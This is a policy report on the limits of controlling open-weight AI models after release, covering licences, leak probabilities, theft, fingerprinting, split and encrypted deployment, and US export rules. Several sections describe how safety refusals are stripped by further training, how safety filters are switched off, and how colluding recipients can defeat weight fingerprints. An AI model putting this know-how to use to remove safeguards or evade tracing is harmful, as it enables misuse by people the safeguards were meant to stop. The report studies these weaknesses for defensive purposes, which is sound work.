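Monitoring ends because weights are ordinary files. Anyone who has them can copy them, run them without an internet connection and give them to someone else, and none of these actions sends a signal to the host or developer. The host loses track of a model even when everyone who handles it follows the rules.

### What the files do after a download

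The common formats for weight files hold only numbers and labels showing where each number belongs in the model, so the file cannot contact anyone by itself. Some commercial software checks its licence over the internet each time it starts and won't run if the check fails. A developer could write a program like that for its model, but a user could load the same weights with a different program.

Any copy of the weights, including a copy of a copy, works as well as the original. Copying is also quick. The largest Llama 2 model is 129 gigabytes, which would take about 17 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, or about four minutes to save on a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second.

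Software used with the weights may still contact the host, for example to check for a newer version. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the company's programming libraries also collect some usage data by default. One setting turns this off, and another, offline mode, stops all contact with the site. If a version check gets no answer within ten seconds, the library normally uses the local copy.

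Hugging Face suggests offline mode for people who have a slow network and don't need the latest version of a file, so a machine that stops contacting the host is not suspicious.

### What a developer can revoke

Revoking a user's access on Hugging Face does not affect the files they already have. To control those copies, the developer has to rely on its licence.

The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma 3 and many related models but not the newer Gemma 4, reserve Google's right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise". Google could easily do this to a model running on its own cloud service, but the terms describe no way to do it to a copy on someone else's computer.

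If Google ends the agreement because a user has broken it, the user must delete every copy of the model and its derivatives that they possess or control. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also requires deletion when Meta ends the licence. Neither document requires proof of deletion, and the developer has to discover the breach first. A company with a legal department would probably comply, but someone who gave a false name can ignore the demand, and the developer may not know where to send it.

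A record of verified recipients is more useful here than a public download count because the developer can use it to contact recipients and, if necessary, sue them. The record still cannot show whether a recipient has deleted the files.

### Following one lawful copy

When customers run a model through a cloud service, the site that distributes the model can lose track of it without anyone doing anything wrong. Exoscale's *Import Gated Models* explains how customers of this European cloud company can run a gated model on its machines. The customer accepts the model's terms on Hugging Face, creates an access token and gives it to Exoscale. Exoscale downloads the files to the data centre the customer has chosen. It needs the token only for this import and then uses its stored copy.

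Companies also keep copies of models for their own staff. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes a product that gives an organisation a private, central store for its models, including a cached version of Hugging Face's site. Employees can then download a model from that store instead of from the public host.

In the invented example below, an engineer uses both services, and the licence allows everything that happens.

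| Date | What happens | What Hugging Face records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Exoscale imports the model with the engineer's token | A download by the engineer's account |
| 2 March | The company's app starts using Exoscale's copy | Nothing |
| 1 June | The app answers its millionth question | Nothing |
| 10 June | The company puts the model in its internal store | Another download by the same account |
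| 11 to 30 June | 300 employees fetch it from the store | Nothing |
| 1 July | The developer revokes the engineer's access | The revocation |
| 2 July | The app and the employees' copies still work | Nothing |

Other organisations still have records. Exoscale knows its customer and the name of the imported model, and the company's internal store may log which employees fetched it. Investigators could ask for these records, but they would first have to learn that the copies exist. The developer would see two downloads by one engineer and could easily conclude that the engineer was trying the model out.

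Exoscale leaves customers responsible for following the licence. This is reasonable for a storage business, but it means the organisation holding the files does not take over the developer's job of checking how people use them.

### Passing the model on

Many licences let recipients give the weights to others. Google requires anyone who does so to include the agreement and a notice, pass on the restrictions on use, and mark any files they have changed. Meta's conditions are similar. Neither company requires the person sharing the weights to keep a list of recipients or report them, so even lawful sharing can leave the developer with no record.

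People can also share weights over a peer-to-peer network, where participants who have the file send pieces of it directly to those who want it. No central host receives all the requests, and the file stays available as long as enough participants keep sharing it. A developer that finds the network may be able to see some participants' IP addresses, but not copies they made earlier or moved to other machines.

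Derivatives of a model are harder to track because their files differ from the original. A host can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but changing a single number in a file changes its hash. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for harm. Tse and colleagues report that derivatives uploaded to hosting sites do not reliably keep the original licence's restrictions on use.

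Someone can reproduce much of a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, without passing on the original weights. Google's terms for Gemma count the second model as a derivative if the aim is to make it perform like Gemma. But its files need not contain any of Gemma's weights, so a search for copies of those weights would miss it.

### How likely is a leak?

If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking a model's weights, they all keep the weights private with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them will leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is the same formula applied to UK Biobank's researchers, and we can use it to work out how reliable the recipients of a model would have to be.

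If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5% with 100 recipients and 99.3% with 5,000.

| Recipients | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the risk of a leak below 10% with 5,000 recipients, a developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be below about one in 47,000. The developer could not confirm this from experience, because even if 5,000 earlier recipients had leaked nothing, it could be 95% confident only that each recipient's chance was below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

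The risk of a leak also grows over time. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients is 9.5% in the first year and 26% over three years. A leak in the third year may do less harm, though, if better models are freely available by then.

### Dependence, deterrence and theft

In practice, leaks by different recipients are not independent, because some causes, such as how much outsiders want the model, affect all recipients. Suppose a model is equally likely to be popular or unpopular, and each recipient's chance of leaking it, *p*, is 0.19% if it is popular and 0.01% if it is not. The average is still 0.1%. With 5,000 recipients, a leak is almost certain in the first case and has a 39% chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 70%, compared with 99.3% if leaks were independent. OPT-175B and LLaMA may have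 differed in this way.

Recipients who share a server also share the risk that someone breaks into it. If 5,000 people work at 50 organisations with one server each, and a break-in is the only danger, the developer has to count 50 risks. If each is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is only 4.9%. But if any of the 5,000 people can copy the files from a server, the developer has to count people instead of servers. Approving whole organisations rather than individuals therefore shortens the list of recipients but doesn't necessarily make a leak less likely.

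Deterrence lowers *p*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, but it helps much more when the group is small. If the threat of a lawsuit halves *p* from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 100 recipients falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. Among 5,000 recipients, it falls only from 99.3% to 92%. The threat is also probably weaker in a large group, since investigators would have 5,000 suspects unless each copy carried a weight fingerprint, a hidden mark that identifies its recipient.

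The weights can also be stolen from the developer or the host, even if the developer approves nobody. If the chance of theft is *q* and each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of leaking the weights, the total chance that they get out is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*. With *q* at 2% and *p* at 0.1%, the total is about 3% for ten recipients, and most of it comes from theft. The developer would then gain more from securing its own computers than from vetting the ten recipients more strictly. With 5,000 recipients, better security would barely change the total.

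Nobody has good figures for *q*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. That changed in October 2026, when the Fireworks AI break-ins compromised model weights, among other material.

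### Safeguards can be lost along the way

A provider of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate programs that check prompts and answers. A developer can release similar programs with open weights, but Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial for users to disable. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so users download them with the model. However, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, and developers can only hope to make that training laborious.

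On a closed service, a program that blocks a harmful request can also alert the provider. When someone runs the model on their own machine, nobody outside is alerted, even if the safeguard works perfectly.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published tests of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Curry (2026) reports in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that researchers used existing tools to remove the models' protections within minutes. The models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon, writing software to steal credit card data, and producing stories about child sexual abuse.

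The tests are good evidence that these two models' refusals did not last, but weaker evidence that the models were dangerous, since a model can answer a question about weapons without giving instructions that work. Both models were also more than a year old at the time. But Casper and colleagues found little reason to expect other models to do much better. When outside teams tested methods designed to resist tampering, even the best methods resisted it only briefly. Casper and colleagues add that defeating even a much more resistant model might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

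Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own medical notes could therefore make the model less safe and not notice unless it repeated the safety tests.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data offers more lasting protection, because a user cannot restore an ability the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge. A user can still give the model a document that contains the missing information. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when researchers supplied a relevant text.

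### What a takedown still achieves

A host can remove a model that turns out to be dangerous. Copies survive, but most people look for models on a few well-known sites. If a model disappears from those sites, anyone who wants it has to find another source and judge whether its files are genuine and free of malware. Bengio and colleagues call removal "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but note that motivated people can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

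How much a takedown helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 10,000 people are casually interested in misusing a model and 20 are determined to. If a takedown stops 80% of the casual group and none of the determined one, the number of misusers falls from 10,020 to 2,020. That would be a large improvement for abusive images, because each additional user can create more victims. It would help much less against a biological attack, which a single determined group might carry out.

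A host that removed a model one day after release could still leave tens of thousands of copies in circulation, since a model with 3 million downloads a month has about 100,000 a day. The host also has to find every re-upload, and Casper and colleagues note that sites with very large numbers of models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules.

### Large models still need large computers

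To run a large model, a user needs its files and enough memory to hold them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to 500 gigabytes. If each data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the user would need at least 25 chips for the full model or seven for the compressed one, plus some extra memory for the calculations.

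A server with eight such chips costs well over $100,000, but seven chips could be rented for $14 an hour at about $2 per chip, the hourly price implied by the Llama 2 example. That price would stop few people who had a serious reason to use the model. However, the cloud company would have a record of the renter's account, payment and hours of use.

What else the cloud company knows depends on the service. Exoscale requires customers to name the model they want to import. A company that rents out bare machines might know only that a customer used seven chips for nine hours, which could equally have been for a scientific simulation. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main misusers of such models. These groups are also the most able to buy their own machines instead of renting.

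The hardware barrier also falls over time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. Epoch AI's more recent *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models of any size, including those too big for a home computer, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

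The model that runs on the gaming chip is usually a different, smaller one. Someone who obtained a leaked model with a trillion parameters would still need enough memory to run it, even if a smaller model could do the same work a year later. Until such a smaller model exists, cloud companies may be able to notice some of the people running the large one.

### Looking for misuse indirectly

In the November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues conclude that after an open release, developers can no longer observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They describe the methods for monitoring after release as underdeveloped. The framework is unusually direct about these limits, given that Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself.

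Developers of open models can still learn about misuse indirectly, from misuse of similar closed models, derivatives that people post publicly, and warnings shared between organisations. For example, if a closed-model provider finds criminals using its model for a new type of fraud, the developer of a similar open model can assume that others are trying the same thing with private copies. The developer could then warn banks, even though it could not identify anyone using its own model.

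Tse and colleagues write that these methods "do not close the visibility gap". They see customer checks and usage monitoring, by hosting sites and by businesses that run models for others, as the main controls left after release. A business that runs a model for its customers can observe their requests much as a closed-model provider does, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home sends no requests through such a business.

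## Can a leaked copy be traced, or its use still be controlled?

A developer can trace some leaks by giving each approved person a slightly different copy of the weights. It can also keep control over how a model is used by withholding something the user needs to run it, but then the user doesn't have the complete model. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but there is little sign that developers of popular open-weight models use either.

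### A different copy for each person

To make copies traceable, the developer keeps an unmarked original and changes a small part of the weights for each recipient. The changes form a code, or weight fingerprint, which the developer records next to the recipient's name. If the model later appears on a public site, the developer reads the code and looks up the name. Copying the file doesn't remove the fingerprint, because the copy has the same weights.

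Fingerprinting works only if the unmarked original stays secret, as Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) assume in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. A developer therefore can't start fingerprinting a model it has already published, because anyone could use the unmarked version instead.

Many marks described as fingerprints or watermarks are the same in every copy of a model, so they identify only the model. Such a mark could have confirmed that the files posted in March 2023 were Meta's LLaMA, but not whose copy they came from. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model was watermarked, but does not appear to have said whether the watermark identified the customer.

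Other marks are hidden in text or images and show which model produced them. Casper and colleagues note that some of these marks depend on the program that selects each word, and users who run the model themselves can switch that program off. Developers can build others into the weights. According to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), built-in text marks generally survive compression but become harder to detect after fine-tuning or merging. If every copy produces the same pattern, an output mark can link a text to a model but not to the person who received the weights.

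*ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing leaks of jointly trained models, treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities. A developer choosing a fingerprinting method would need to check for all three.

### Secret answers and patterned parameters

One way to fingerprint a model's weights is to train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt that only the developer knows. For example, most models might continue "On rainy Sundays my uncle likes to" with "read" or "sleep", while the marked copy would say "whittle". Each recipient's copy has its own set of prompts and responses.

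*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that the original model could plausibly give but is unlikely to. Completely random answers are more distinctive, but training a model to give them does more damage to its other abilities.

A secret response lets the developer test a suspicious online service without seeing its weights. But each test may reveal a question to the service's operator. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each question works only once, so a model needs many of them.

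The other kind of fingerprint is a pattern of small changes to the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Lenovo. The developer gives each user a secret key and adjusts the weights at 50 places in the model so that a calculation with that key comes out close to zero. To check a suspicious copy, the developer repeats the calculation with the user's key and with random keys. If the user's key gives unusually small results at enough of the 50 places, the copy probably came from that user. This check requires the leaked weights, so it doesn't work on a service that only returns answers.

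Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A secret phrase makes a marked copy use a particular expert, which represents one digit of the recipient's code. The developer can read the digits from the copy's weights, if it has access to them, or infer the digits from the copy's answers.

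### How long must the code be?

A code of *b* bits, each 0 or 1, has 2^*b* possible values. Giving each of 5,000 recipients a different code takes at least 13 bits, since 12 bits give only 4,096 codes and 13 give 8,192. Even 3 million recipients would need only 22 bits.

Language models can hold much longer codes. Liu and colleagues normally use 16 digits with four possible values each, which gives 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible codes. *EditMark* (2025) embeds 128 bits.

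Spare codes reduce the risk of accusing the wrong person. With 13 bits, 5,000 recipients use 61% of the possible codes, so if damage to the weights completely scrambled a code, the result would probably match another recipient's. With 32 bits, only about one code in 860,000 is in use, so a scrambled code would almost certainly match nobody, and the developer would know that it couldn't read the mark.

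### Recipients who compare copies

A single recipient doesn't know which of the model's billions of numbers carry the fingerprint. Two recipients can find some of them by comparing their copies, because the copies differ only where their fingerprints do. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) sets out the usual assumption that such colluders can choose either value where their codes differ, but can't change anything where the codes agree, because they see no difference there.

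Suppose Ann's code is 0110 and Ben's is 0011. Their codes match in the first and third digits, and they can choose the other two, so they could produce a copy marked 0111. If that is Carla's code, the developer will blame Carla.

Collusion-resistant codes are designed to identify at least one of the colluders without accusing anyone innocent. They are long and partly random, so any small group will have the same digits in many places by chance, and colluders can't find the marks in those places. The developer scores every recipient by how closely their code matches the leaked one and accuses only those with very high scores.

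Early codes of this kind were impractical because their length grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square, and proved that no code could grow more slowly. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the best achievable length as roughly 2*c*² ln *n*, where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* is the number of recipients and ln is the natural logarithm. For 5,000 recipients, the formula gives these lengths:

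| Colluders | Approximate code length |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68 bits |
| 5 | 430 bits |
| 10 | 1,700 bits |
| 20 | 6,800 bits |

A real code would have to be longer to keep the risk of accusing an innocent person very low. Doubling the number of recipients to 10,000 adds only about 8% to the length, but doubling the number of colluders quadruples it. A developer can therefore approve many more people without making the code much longer, as long as few of them work together.

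Simple fingerprints work poorly against collusion. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several organisations train together, found that ordinary marks identified a lone leaker about as well as its collusion-resistant design did, but failed when participants colluded. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that colluders could easily make an image generator whose fingerprint did not reliably match any of theirs. The paper's design tries to prevent this by making a model built from combined copies work badly, so there is little point in leaking it.

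For language models, Nasery and colleagues assign each secret question to a random subset of the copies. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, they almost always identified at least one colluder once each copy contained about 500 secret responses. The number of responses needed to guarantee this rises very steeply with the number of colluders. They argue that large groups are unlikely because the colluders would have to run all their copies side by side, which multiplies the cost. That argument does not cover colluders who combine their copies into a single model.

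Liu and colleagues tested combined copies. They report identifying at least one colluder in groups of up to 100, but that test had only 100 recipients and all of them were colluding, so the method could not have accused an innocent recipient. With 10,000 recipients, their normal 32-bit code could reliably trace groups of up to five, and a 48-bit code could trace groups of up to 20. These codes can be shorter than the formula suggests because the researchers could measure how many colluders had each digit, which reveals more than a single altered code. When the evidence fitted more than one group, their method accused nobody.

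### How well do fingerprints survive?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five language models with about 7 billion to 31 billion parameters. They generated up to 10,000 different codes for each model and identified every unaltered copy correctly. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from text answers alone, using 128 questions per copy.

The marked copies kept an average of 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but some scores fell further than the average. One model's reading score dropped from 45.7% to 38.3%, which a paying customer would probably notice.

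After fine-tuning, the researchers could still read at least 98% of the digits. But the fine-tuning was brief, with 300 steps of two examples each, and a company adapting a model to its own work might use many thousands of examples. The researchers could also read every digit from the weights after compressing them to four bits per parameter. Some other alterations hid up to two-thirds of the digits from one reading method, but a second method recovered them.

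Nasery and colleagues used far more marks. In their main test, they added 24,576 secret responses to Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of quality. When they added 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on a standard dataset, over 60% of the responses survived, which is plenty for recognising the model. If the developer asks 100 of the secret questions and gets 60 of the expected answers, the chance that an unrelated model would give the same result is less than one in a million, according to their formula.

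Merging is harder for a mark to survive because it dilutes the marked weights with another model's. *FPEdit* (2025) compared several fingerprints that identify only the model by merging marked and unmarked versions of Llama 2 in different proportions. One older method kept all its fingerprints in every mixture, but it made the model worse and used garbled text that was easy to spot. *FPEdit* presents its own method, which was almost unaffected by compression, as a compromise between surviving merging and staying hidden.

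Making thousands of marked copies also used to take a lot of computation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt2Fingerprint* that earlier methods needed a separate training run for every fingerprint. They instead trained a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into the necessary changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues prepare a set of reusable changes once, which took about two hours or less for each of the two models they timed. A desktop computer could then make a marked copy of either model in a few seconds.

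These results are encouraging, but most come from researchers testing their own methods against alterations they chose. Casper and colleagues report that no standard test exists for how well marks survive realistic sequences of changes, such as fine-tuning followed by compression. They also warn that even fairly robust marks can fail against sophisticated tampering. A developer who finds no mark can't conclude that the copy never had one.

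### Hosts send everyone the same file

Hugging Face's gate limits which accounts can download a repository, but everyone with access receives identical files. Sending everyone the same stored files makes hosting cheap.

Storing a separate copy of the largest Llama 2 model for each of 5,000 recipients would take 645,000 gigabytes instead of 129. A host could instead make each copy on request, but it would still have to connect the download system to the developer's secret codes. Liu and colleagues' method changes only some of the weights, so a host could save space by keeping the unchanged weights in shared files, though existing model repositories aren't organised this way.

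Marking each copy differently also complicates security checks. Users can confirm that a download is genuine by comparing its hash with one the developer has published, but each marked copy has a different hash, so the developer would need to provide a separate hash or digital signature for each recipient. A host searching for exact re-uploads would need a list of 5,000 hashes.

A developer with a few dozen recipients can avoid most of these problems by sending the files itself. Per-recipient marks would achieve little for a model that anyone can download anonymously, even if hosts supported them, because each mark could be traced only to an IP address.

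### Whose copy leaked, and who leaked it?

A fingerprint identifies the copy that leaked, but the recipient of that copy may have had nothing to do with the leak. Someone could have stolen their access token and downloaded the model in their name, or broken into a cloud service where they were running it, as the attackers did at Fireworks AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may obtain weights illicitly, yet they describe their method as tracing the licensee who leaked the model.

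Legitimate sharing causes the same difficulty. If an engineer downloads a marked model and puts it in the company's internal store, all 300 employees who fetch it receive copies with the engineer's mark. The developer could confidently trace a leak to the company but not to a particular employee. UK Biobank faced this problem when it traced data to two hospitals, which said that unregistered people had used a colleague's access.

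The recipient might also suspect the developer of forging the copy, since the developer keeps the list of codes and can put anyone's mark on a copy. A thief who stole the list and the original weights could do the same, so a court would want to know how the developer protected them. Cryptographers have designed "asymmetric" fingerprinting schemes, in which the seller cannot forge a buyer's copy, but these add another step to each download.

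The risk of a false match also grows with the number of recipients. If each innocent recipient has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a leaked copy by accident, the chance that at least one of 5,000 does so is about 0.5%. That is low enough to justify an investigation, but a developer would want other evidence before suing someone. The host's request log might show that the recipient's account downloaded the model from an unfamiliar country, which would suggest that the account had been stolen. If the developer had verified the recipient's identity, it could also call the recipient and ask.

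Fingerprints may deter leaks even if detection sometimes fails. *BlackCATT* argues that the threat remains because colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being detected. But the developer can read a fingerprint only by obtaining or querying the leaked copy, so a recipient who quietly passes the model to one friend to run at home is unlikely to be caught.

### Keeping part of the model back

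Some designs try to let the developer keep control of a model after release, rather than act only once it leaks. Casper and colleagues discuss three: splitting the model between two computers, locking it to approved hardware, and encrypting the computation. They note that none is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently, but they consider them possible intermediate stages before a full release.

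In a split deployment, the user downloads most of the model's layers, and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The user's machine runs its layers, sends the intermediate results to the server, and gets back what it needs to continue. The developer can count requests, suspend a user, or shut down the server. A leaked copy of the user's layers won't work by itself.

A language model has to repeat this exchange for every word or word fragment it writes. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds at least 25 seconds to a 500-word answer. The user also can't work offline. And attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers from what the server sends back. Casper and colleagues say that this is easy when the hidden part is small, and that researchers don't yet know how much of a large model the developer would have to withhold to make it difficult.

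Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. In one version, the weights stay encrypted on disk, and a protected area of the chip decrypts them only after checking that the user has permission. The user can keep the model on their own premises but can't copy usable weights out of the chip. This protection works only if the chip maker built the secure area correctly.

Hardware locking also requires every user to own suitable hardware. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) ruled the method out for models with billions of parameters because they considered suitable graphics chips unavailable, although Nvidia had described a secure mode for its H100 chips in 2023. Casper and colleagues expect the cost to exclude organisations with fewer resources, and think hardware locking could be useful only in niche applications.

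Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish encrypted weights that anyone can run, while keeping the only key that decrypts the answers. Users would then need the developer's help to read any answer, no matter how many copies of the weights were circulating.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and 12 days. Casper and colleagues say that existing tools can in practice handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion.

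### The OML proposal

Cheng and colleagues want models that people can run locally but that work properly only with the owner's permission. They call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". For each question, the user would send the owner a coded summary and receive a permission that works only for that question. Without the permission, the model would give poor answers.

Users who hold the whole program can delete a simple permission check at its start. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a check is possible in theory if a powerful form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, works for AI models. They don't suggest that it is practical today.

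They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power who may ask unlimited questions, because that person could train a new model on the answers. An owner would therefore have to limit how many questions each user can ask, as the provider of a closed model can.

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, is much less ambitious. It releases working weights that contain secret responses to certain questions. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a licence, put down a deposit, and report every use. Inspectors pose as customers and ask those questions. If a service gives the expected answer but has not reported that use, the company loses money from its deposit. A company that hid 10% of its use would have about a 96% chance of being caught after 30 questions.

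This scheme could work for businesses that want to keep their deposits. It can't stop a harmful answer, because the inspectors only look for unreported use afterwards. It also can't restrain someone who never signed the licence or who runs a leaked copy in private.

Developers have published little about using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models, as of October 2025, and for several image and video generators. They found no mention of methods for tracing models or releasing them in stages. They caution that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, and a company that secretly fingerprints its models has an obvious reason not to disclose it. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the models examined, has since released GLM-5.3 in stages.

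## How do export, AI and privacy laws treat restricted downloads?

The laws that apply to a model can depend on whether its developer lets anyone download it or approves people one by one. In the United States, requiring approval may bring a model under export rules that don't apply to an open release. In the European Union, some download restrictions disqualify the developer from an exemption from parts of the AI Act, and collecting downloaders' names creates duties under data-protection law. None of the laws described here requires a host to check who downloads an ordinary open-weight model.

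### Published weights in US export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control what people may send out of the United States, including software and technology. Sending a file abroad is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as one, called a "deemed export". If a Brazilian student in Boston receives such technology, the law treats it as exported to Brazil, unless the student is a permanent US resident.

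The export regulations do not cover unclassified software or technology that has been published, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website counts, as does offering it through a subscription that anyone who wants the material can buy.

A model that anyone can download and share fits this description well. The Bureau also said in January 2025 that it generally did not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models.

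A gated model is harder to classify. If the gate automatically approves everyone who fills in a form, the model resembles the subscription. If a person chooses among the applicants, the model is no longer available to the public in the ordinary sense. The licence matters too. Google DeepMind forbids recipients of AlphaFold 3 from sharing the weights outside their organisation, so those weights would fail the test however many people the company approved. Meta lets people pass on Llama if they include the licence and credit the company, and the regulation doesn't specify whether conditions like these count as restrictions on dissemination.

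Some institutions interpret the exclusion more narrowly. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one that the public can use "with no access controls", which would rule out even an automatic gate. This guidance does not bind the government or the courts, but a cautious company lawyer might give the same advice.

The Bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and most items that fall under the regulations but aren't on the list can go to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to organisations on a government blacklist called the Entity List, and for certain military uses. A developer that gates an unlisted model would therefore mostly need to check applicants against these exceptions.

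Meta refused a robotics researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology access to SAM 3. The institute is on the US Entity List, but US export rules don't stop it from downloading the model if SAM 3 counts as published. If SAM 3 doesn't count as published because Meta restricts access, Meta would probably need a licence to approve the researcher. Vetting applicants can therefore create legal duties that a developer would have avoided by releasing the model to everyone.

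Developers that stage their releases might also invoke the part of the exclusion that covers material sent to researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends to make it public once it is accepted for publication. The examples in the eCFR include datasets and algorithms. A university laboratory that shares weights with reviewers before a paper comes out could plausibly rely on this. A company that gives security partners early access would have a harder time, because no journal or conference is deciding whether to accept the model.

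The Bureau can also narrow the exclusion. Export controls still cover files that are ready to 3D-print a gun, and some encryption software, even after someone posts them online. The Bureau could write a similar exception for model weights, though it would do little about copies already abroad.

### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

The control list briefly had an entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created it under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to any country, with exceptions for some companies in allied countries. The Bureau reasoned that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The framework placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API.

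The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. King & Spalding, a law firm, explains that "closed-weight" meant the weights were not publicly available. A model that only approved people could download would presumably have counted as closed, even if hundreds of laboratories had it.

Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to apply it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, though many people took the announcement as the end of 4E091. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, explains that this was because Commerce had not finished repealing it.

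The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule from 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. No entry specific to AI model weights has replaced it, so a developer now has to classify a gated model under the general rules.

The November rule regulates computing power instead. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The exporter must also be able to show how the data centre checks its customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant change, because the Bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover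 providing computing capacity.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented chips are one possible chokepoint, since someone who downloads a very large model still needs hardware to run it. But the November rule applies only above 12 million units of processing performance per data centre or group of linked data centres, roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A person who rents seven chips to run a compressed trillion-parameter model would add little to that total.

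### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, rather than 4E091, to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter tells a particular exporter that it now needs a licence for something that did not need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

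Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, but the legal reasons were less clear. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military uses the models served. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

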